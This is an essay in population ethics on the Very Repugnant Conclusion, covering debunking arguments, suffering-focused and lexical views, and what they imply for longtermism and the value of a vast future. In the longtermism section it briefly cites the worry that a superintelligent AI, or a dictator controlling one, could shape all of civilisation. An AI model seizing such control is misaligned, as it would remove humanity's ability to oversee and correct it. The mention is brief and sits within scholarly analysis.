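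Tännsjö concedes that the conclusion may seem repugnant if the bad lives contain terrible suffering at every moment. But he thinks the reaction then comes from the intensity of suffering at a moment, which has nothing to do with the Very Repugnant Conclusion as such. Anyone who shares the concern can adopt a total view other than utilitarianism that gives extra weight to more intense suffering. Prioritarianism, which maximises a sum of welfare weighted in favour of the worse-off, is an existing view of this general kind. Tännsjö recommends that the extra weight increase gradually, so that intense suffering can still be outweighed. He is not sure that the concern survives scrutiny, and as a self-described hard-nosed utilitarian he prefers the unweighted sum.

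This defence does not remove the objection. The Very Repugnant Conclusion covers every kind of very bad life, so a theory that implies it also implies the version with constant torment, not only the one with mildly unpleasant millennia. Tännsjö himself grants that a single counterexample would make the Repugnant Conclusion false, and the same is true of the Very Repugnant Conclusion. A critic can therefore concede that some instances are harmless and still reject total utilitarianism because of the others. Gradual extra weight is still finite, so it does not help someone who believes that no number of barely good lives could justify the torment.

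### Do the debunking explanations apply to torment?

Huemer offers four explanations of why people might wrongly find the Repugnant Conclusion repugnant. All four concern the comparison between excellent and barely good lives, and they work less well when some of the lives are full of torment.

An egoistic bias leads us to imagine living in each world and prefer the one where we would be happier, which ignores how many people get to live at all. In *Why We Ought to Accept the Repugnant Conclusion* (2002), Tännsjö also warns against asking which world we would like to live in. According to Huemer, Tännsjö suggests comparing the certainty of living in the larger world with a small chance of living in the excellent one and a large chance of not existing.

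We can ask the same question about populations A and B, where B has 10 billion lives at −100 and 3 trillion at +1. A ticket for B gives a 1 in 301 chance of a life at −100 and otherwise a life at +1. A ticket for A gives a 1 in 301 chance of a life at +100 and otherwise no life. B's ticket has twice the expected welfare, about 0.66 against 0.33, yet it seems reasonable to refuse it. Someone who refuses it is taking the numbers into account, so egoistic bias does not explain the refusal.

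Another explanation is that we cannot imagine large numbers. A million people and a billion people feel much the same, so we may not appreciate how much value an enormous population of barely good lives contains. Parfit answers that we don't need to picture any particular number to understand the belief that no number of such lives would be enough. Mogensen (2022), in *Against Large Number Scepticism*, also finds the case for distrusting these intuitions unconvincing.

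If the explanation is sound, it does apply to torment. When we ask whether any number of barely good lives could make up for a single life of torment, only the number of good lives is too large to imagine. Pummer's *Intuitions about large number cases* reports that some philosophers use the same reasoning to discount the intuition that no number of hangnails could be worse than torture. But in the usual version of the Very Repugnant Conclusion, the victims are also too numerous to imagine. If we feel barely worse about 10 billion victims than about a million, we underestimate the harm as well as the good.

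Huemer also argues that we underestimate how much small amounts add up to. In one experiment, people were more willing to wear seatbelts when psychologists told them the risk of injury over a lifetime rather than per trip. Huemer's other example is a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick, which would be about 18 million miles thick after 50 folds. This analogy is weaker, because each fold doubles the thickness, while each additional life adds only its own welfare.

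His example of speed limits bears more directly on terrible harms. A much lower limit would save lives but make driving less convenient, and few people support one, so in practice we let many small benefits outweigh some deaths. This gives the offsetting premise some support. But the example differs from population B, where the victims get nothing that makes their lives worth living. Drivers who bear the risk usually share in the convenience, and most people who die in crashes have had lives worth living.

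Huemer's remaining explanation is that we undervalue barely good lives. It is hard to tell a life at +2 from one at −1, so we may picture the larger population as slightly miserable. Tännsjö suggests that even ordinary lives in rich countries may be barely good. Petersen, in *On the Repugnance of the Repugnant Conclusion*, objects that a privileged person could lose an arm, become considerably worse off and still have a life worth living. Tännsjö answers that disabled people often report that their lives are no worse once they have adapted. Petersen doubts this is true of everyone, and cites people with mental illness who told him their lives were worth living but much worse than before.

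Even if Tännsjö is right, his argument changes only our view of the 3 trillion people at +1. It makes population B as a whole look less bleak, but we have no similar reason to think we have misjudged the 10 billion people at −100. The main challenge to the intuition about torment is therefore still the doubt about how well we judge large numbers and small amounts. That doubt should make us less confident that no number of barely good lives could outweigh the torment, but it gives us no reason to think that some number could.

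### Parfit's late change of mind and the 2021 joint statement

In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, published in 2017 after his death, Parfit says he was mistaken to reject the principle that an outcome is in one way better if it benefits people more in total. He had rejected it because it seemed to lead to the Repugnant Conclusion, but he came to think that an implausible conclusion is not enough to justify rejecting a strong argument.

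He did not come to accept the conclusion. He says he should have combined the principle with another, that an outcome is also in one way better if it benefits each person more. He then compares one million people at welfare level 1,000 with 100 billion people at level 1. The second group has a hundred times as much total welfare, but he thinks it plausible that the first outcome is better, because each person in it benefits a thousand times more.

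The 2017 article was one of the sources for a joint statement by 29 philosophers, economists and other researchers, including Tännsjö, Spears, Budolfson and Asheim. Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021), in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, make three claims:

1. The fact that a theory implies the Repugnant Conclusion is not enough to show that it is inadequate.
2. The fact that many plausible principles imply it is no reason to doubt that ethics exists or is coherent.
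3. Other properties of a theory matter too, and may be decisive.

They neither endorse nor oppose the Repugnant Conclusion, total utilitarianism or any population policy. They also leave open whether avoiding the conclusion is desirable in a theory, and whether the conclusion is well defined.

Some readers complained that the statement offered little new argument and amounted to an appeal to authority. One pointed out that it was not a balanced survey, and that 30 equally prominent researchers might have signed the opposite. Spears replied that the statement's first claim is a substantive position in population ethics, and that joint statements are common in interdisciplinary fields such as climate research. The statement shows that many specialists do not regard the Repugnant Conclusion as disqualifying, but not how common their view is.

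It never mentions the Very Repugnant Conclusion, and its first claim does not extend to that conclusion. Someone could agree that a theory can be acceptable even if it implies the milder conclusion, and still reject any theory that lets barely good lives outweigh torment. The third claim allows for this, since avoiding the Very Repugnant Conclusion could be one of the other properties that prove decisive. The second claim applies more easily to the Very Repugnant Conclusion, because a surprising implication of plausible principles is no more reason to give up on ethics in one case than in the other.

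The authors reached their agreement by different routes, and some of them reject some of the routes. Besides the debunking explanations, Zuber and colleagues list four:

- **Impossibility theorems** may be good arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion, and similar repugnance arises for most theories once we add lives to an unaffected population. This carries over, because Spears and Budolfson's theorem covers the Very Repugnant Conclusion.
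- **The idea of a life worth living** may be too unclear for the conclusion to be a useful test. This carries over in part. It is hard to say exactly where neutral lies, but a life of constant torment is below it on any reasonable account.
- **Person-affecting views**, which assess outcomes by how they affect particular people, may see nothing wrong with the larger population if a barely good life is the best that each of its members could have. This does not carry over, since the victims of torment would have been better off never existing, or at least have lives that are bad for them.
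- **Practical choices** may never involve populations as large as the conclusion requires, so theories that imply it may give the same advice as theories that avoid it. This carries over only in part, because a future of realistic size could still contain many terrible lives alongside a far larger number of good ones.

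## What it means for the value of a vast future

### A future with 1% of its lives in torment

Suppose that 10^16 people will live in the future, 1% of them at a welfare level of −100 and the rest at +2. The 100 trillion people in torment contribute −10^16 and the others contribute 1.98 × 10^16, so the total is 9.8 × 10^15. Total utilitarianism therefore implies that this future is far better than an empty one.

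That result depends heavily on how much suffering counts. If a unit of negative welfare counts 1.98 times as much as a unit of positive welfare, the total is zero. If it counts three times as much, the total is −1.02 × 10^16, and extinction would be the better outcome. The Very Repugnant Conclusion follows at any finite weight, but a real future has a particular mix of lives, so people who disagree modestly about the weight of suffering can reach opposite conclusions about whether humanity's survival is good.

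We also can't tell from the numbers what the lives at +2 are like. They could be what Ajantaival (2022), in *Minimalist extended very repugnant conclusions are the least repugnant*, calls "rollercoaster" lives, in which bliss slightly outweighs unbearable suffering. Some of the barely good lives that Parfit imagined were also like this. Someone with 1,002 units of happiness and 1,000 units of suffering is at +2. If all the better-off people in our example had such lives, the total would be the same, although everyone would suffer terribly. Counting suffering 1% more heavily would move each of these lives from +2 to −8.

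A total utilitarian can answer that these people are glad to have lived, and that anyone who thinks such a life is not worth living has not really imagined one at +2. This assumes that bliss can make up for unbearable suffering, at least within one life, and some philosophers deny that.

### Views on which nothing offsets suffering

Ajantaival defends what he calls minimalist views, on which welfare is the absence of something bad, such as frustration, craving or pain. A life cannot be better than untroubled, so there is no positive welfare to offset anyone's suffering. Happiness still matters when it relieves suffering. He quotes Peter Singer, who compares a new preference to a debit in a ledger that is cancelled when the preference is satisfied. On these views, the 3 trillion barely good lives in population B add nothing, and the 10 billion lives of torment make B worse than population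 A.

The excellent lives in A add nothing either, so A is no better than an empty world. Ajantaival thinks this seems wrong only because we picture happy people who also help others. He asks us to imagine choosing whether to create happy lives that will never affect anyone else, when nobody, including us, will remember the choice. This may weaken the intuition, but many people will still think that a world of flourishing, isolated lives is better than an empty one.

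Minimalist views also have repugnant implications. If we simply minimise total suffering, creating 10 billion people who each suffer 100 units is an improvement provided it spares more than a trillion others one unit each. With more beneficiaries, the relief for each could be as small as a slightly milder headache. Minimising total suffering also implies what Baker (2024) calls the Negative Repugnant Conclusion, that for any number of hellish lives, some number of barely bad lives would be worse.

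Ajantaival accepts these implications but considers them less repugnant than the Very Repugnant Conclusion, because the beneficiaries are at least relieved of some suffering. He adds that classical utilitarianism has the same implications and another he calls "Creating hell to please the blissful", where adding the worst possible lives can be an improvement if enough blissful people become slightly happier. This is a good reply to a classical utilitarian, but it is less persuasive to someone who objects to creating tormented people for any trivial benefit, including relief from suffering.

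A lexical view avoids the trade by giving unbearable suffering priority over any amount of bearable suffering, but it is hard to say where to draw the line. There could be a thousand grades of pain between a mild ache and torture, each barely worse than the one before. If, for any number of people at one grade, some larger number at the next milder grade would be worse, then by transitivity enough mild aches would be worse than torture. To deny this, we have to say that at some point a barely noticeable difference in pain matters more than any difference in numbers.

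One answer is that some minds may have a real breaking point, at which suffering becomes unbearable. Another is that suffering can be more or less unbearable, so that wholly unbearable suffering has priority over wholly bearable suffering, with a range in between. The second answer is more natural, but it still leaves a break if every two outcomes can be ranked. A defender would have to add that some amounts of suffering within the range are incomparable, or that the point where the priority begins is vague.

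Critics also compare a near-perfect paradise with a small hell. In the paradise, 10 trillion people live in bliss except for one headache each, worth 0.01 units of suffering. In the hell, a million people suffer 100 units each. The paradise contains 100 billion units of suffering and the hell only 100 million, so minimising total suffering favours the hell. A lexical view favours the paradise, because headaches are bearable. But if one in a million people in the paradise is tortured, it has 10 million victims to the hell's one million, so the lexical view favours the hell too. A defender can reply that this paradise contains a hell ten times as large, and that "near-perfect" describes only the proportion of victims. This reply has some force in the torture case but none in the headache case.

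### From mildly bad lives to torture

*The weight of suffering* contains an argument that some suffering is so bad that no amount of other people's well-being can make up for it. Mogensen assumes that any two populations can be ranked, that the ranking is transitive, and that it does not depend on people who are unaffected. He then adds two premises:

- **Torture outweighs mild badness:** some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are almost, but not quite, worth living.
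- **Bad lives can always outweigh good ones:** adding good lives makes an outcome worse if enough bad lives come with them, even if each of those is only slightly bad.

The argument has three steps.

1. A single tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad lives. Otherwise one tortured life would be at least as good as some number k of slightly bad ones. Two tortured lives would then be at least as good as 2k slightly bad ones, three as good as 3k, and so on, which contradicts the first premise.
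2. Take any group of happy people. By the second premise, adding them along with enough slightly bad lives makes the world worse.
3. Replace those slightly bad lives with one tortured life. By step 1, the result is worse still, so adding the happy people and one tortured person makes the world worse.

The happy group can be as large and as happy as we like. If the argument is sound, barely good lives cannot make up for torture, and the Very Repugnant Conclusion is false.

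Total utilitarians reject the first premise, because enough slightly bad lives are together as bad as any amount of torture. Rejecting the second premise instead means accepting that some lives are good enough to justify any number of slightly bad ones, as Carlson's lexical theory implies. Mogensen notes that this implication could matter a great deal for animals, since vast numbers of them may have short lives that are only slightly bad.

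Giving up the assumption that all populations can be ranked helps less. It still follows that some number of tortured lives, perhaps 10 billion, can never be outweighed. Mogensen cites an estimate of 10^28 expected future people, and 10 billion would be only one in 10^18 of them.

Mogensen does not endorse the conclusion. Its most serious problem is that it seems to make extinction the better outcome, since someone in the future will almost certainly be tortured. A defender could set the threshold at suffering so extreme that perhaps nobody will ever experience it, but then the view would have little bearing on real choices. Or they could say that we have reasons to preserve humanity that do not depend on which outcome is better.

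He also doubts that intuition directly supports the conclusion. In Ursula Le Guin's story about the city of Omelas, everyone's happiness depends on the misery of one child, and many readers sympathise with the citizens who leave. Mogensen thinks these readers are reacting to the wrong done to the child. He would not react the same way if the child lived in a distant country and the city's happiness did not depend on her suffering, but rescuing her would destroy that happiness.

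### Preventing extinction and improving the future

Longtermists mainly aim to prevent human extinction and to improve the future that occurs if humanity survives. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, argue for both. Their initial argument for preventing extinction is the total utilitarian calculation from the first section, which assumes that future lives will be significantly good on average.

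Other theories may not support this aim. The table applies several of them to the future in which 1% of 10^16 lives are at −100 and the rest at +2.

| Theory | Is this future better than extinction? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Yes | The total is 9.8 × 10^15. |
| Critical-level utilitarianism, critical level 1 | No | The sum of welfare minus 1 is −2 × 10^14. |
| Average utilitarianism | It depends | The future's average, 0.98, must exceed the average of everyone else. |
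| Typical person-affecting view | No | Nobody is worse off for never existing. |
| Minimising total suffering | No | The future adds at least 10^16 units of suffering. |
| Lexical view with a threshold at −100 | No | No amount of happiness outweighs the torment. |

The case for improving the future does not require the total view. If humanity will survive anyway, nearly all these theories imply that it would be better if fewer people were in torment. The main exceptions are person-affecting views on which outcomes containing different people cannot be compared, which Greaves and MacAskill consider implausible for that reason. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper likewise says that the case for reducing extinction risk depends on our moral view, but that strong longtermism does not.

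Their main example of improving the future is influencing the development of artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans in almost every domain). They worry that such an AI, or a dictator who controls it, could shape a huge civilisation for as long as it lasts. On their most cautious estimate of 10^14 future lives, they calculate that spending $100 on this problem does as much good as saving 100 lives. The same amount saves 0.025 lives if spent on malaria nets and 0.02 if spent on preventing pandemics that could cause extinction. However, the AI figure rests on expert judgement rather than hard evidence, and it assumes that averting a catastrophe is at least as valuable as averting extinction is on the total view.

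Theories that all favour reducing torment can still differ about what else counts as an improvement. Suppose we could raise people in our example from +2 to +3, but only by moving some others from +2 to −100. Total utilitarianism would favour this as long as fewer than about 96 trillion people were moved into torment, and at that limit the number of victims would nearly double. Prioritarianism might oppose the trade, and a lexical view would forbid it even if it added only one victim. The population stays the same size throughout, so we cannot avoid this problem by setting aside questions about creating people.

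When Greaves and MacAskill consider rival axiologies, they discuss risk aversion, priority for the worse-off and person-affecting views, but not the Very Repugnant Conclusion. They allow that humanity's survival might be bad in expectation, but argue that improving the future would still be worthwhile in that case. Both also signed the joint statement on the milder Repugnant Conclusion.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill rejects the view that creating happy people is morally neutral. Because he is uncertain which theory of population ethics is right, he favours a low but positive critical level. In our example, any critical level above 0.98 would make the future worse than extinction. He expects the future to be good partly because people often pursue good things for their own sake but rarely pursue bad things that way. That is a reason to expect relatively few terrible lives,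 but it does not explain what could make up for them. Magnus Vinding, who writes about suffering-focused ethics, objects that MacAskill's chapter on creating happy people does not address whether happy lives can outweigh miserable ones, which is the question the Very Repugnant Conclusion raises.

In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a single serious flaw could make a future lose most of its potential value, even if that future is wonderful by ordinary standards. If bads weigh much more than goods, a small proportion of suffering could be such a flaw. But the essay is about how hard it is to reach a nearly ideal future, not whether barely good lives can outweigh torment.

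### Rival theories in a crowded universe

Tarsney and Thomas prove that, under average utilitarianism, the size of the future matters much more if there are enough people whom our choices do not affect. Without such people, average utilitarianism seems to give longtermists little reason to care how many people will live. For example, if 10 billion people have welfare of +1, it implies that raising them all to +2 is better than creating any number of people at +1.5.

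Suppose there are N unaffected people with average welfare c, and we add n people with average welfare w. The overall average changes by n(w − c)/(N + n). When N is enormous, N + n is almost the same for every option, so the best option is the one with the highest n(w − c). Critical-level utilitarianism ranks the options the same way if the critical level is c. Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for theories on which additional lives have diminishing value and for several egalitarian theories, which come to resemble prioritarianism.

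They illustrate the effect with 10 billion present people at welfare +1 and a 50% risk of a catastrophe that would prevent 10^17 future lives at +2. They calculate how much welfare each present person should give up to reduce the risk by one in a hundred million. Under average utilitarianism, the amount is 0.00000002 units with no unaffected population and 0.00004 units with 10^13 unaffected lives at an average of zero. With 10^20 such lives, it is 0.2 units, about the same as under critical-level utilitarianism.

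Such large unaffected populations are realistic if animals count. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out. Giving less weight to animals with smaller brains and shorter lives reduces the effective number to about 10^13, still a thousand times the present human population. An average utilitarian could ignore everyone outside the part of the universe we can affect. But two people who followed this rule at different times could work against each other and produce an outcome that both considered worse.

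The result makes the case for preventing extinction less dependent on total utilitarianism, but it also makes the alternatives to total utilitarianism less attractive. If the average welfare of those unaffected by the choice is close to zero, average utilitarianism behaves much like total utilitarianism and favours adding population B rather than population A. If that average is negative, as Tarsney and Thomas think plausible for wild animals, adding slightly bad lives can count as an improvement under average utilitarianism. Nobody knows the average, especially if the universe contains large alien civilisations.

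The result also has limits. Average utilitarianism closely matches critical-level utilitarianism only when the unaffected population is much larger than the future population at stake. Asheim and Zuber's rank-discounted utilitarianism comes to resemble a theory that gives absolute priority to the worse-off, rather than one that adds up welfare. Tarsney and Thomas leave incomplete, intransitive and person-affecting theories for future work. Additivity also does not guarantee that survival is good. A theory that aims to minimise total suffering is additive too, and it makes a vast future matter enormously because of the suffering it may contain.

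### Are the populations too large to be realistic?

Longtermists' own estimates of the future population are larger than many instances of the Very Repugnant Conclusion require, which weakens any appeal to the joint statement's point that real choices may never involve such enormous populations. Population B, for example, has about 3 trillion people. Greaves and MacAskill consider scenarios ranging from 10^14 future lives on Earth to 10^45 if digital minds spread across the Milky Way, and they think any reasonable estimate of the expected number is at least 10^24.

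The future of 10^16 lives provides another instance when compared with a smaller future in which 90 trillion people live at +100 and nobody suffers. The smaller future has a total of 9 × 10^15 and the larger one has 9.8 × 10^15, so total utilitarianism favours the larger one, with its 100 trillion people in torment. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is 10^24 lives, a hundred million times as many as in this larger future. Someone who relies on that estimate to show that the far future matters most cannot dismiss this comparison on the grounds that its numbers are too large.

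A better reply is that we are unlikely to face such a choice. A civilisation that could support 10^16 people might also be able to prevent torment and give most of them excellent lives, and total utilitarianism would favour doing so if it took few resources. But if resources were limited and barely good lives required far fewer of them, the theory could favour creating as many such lives as possible, even if some people would live in torment as a result. Whether a future civilisation would face that trade-off is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between biological and digital populations.
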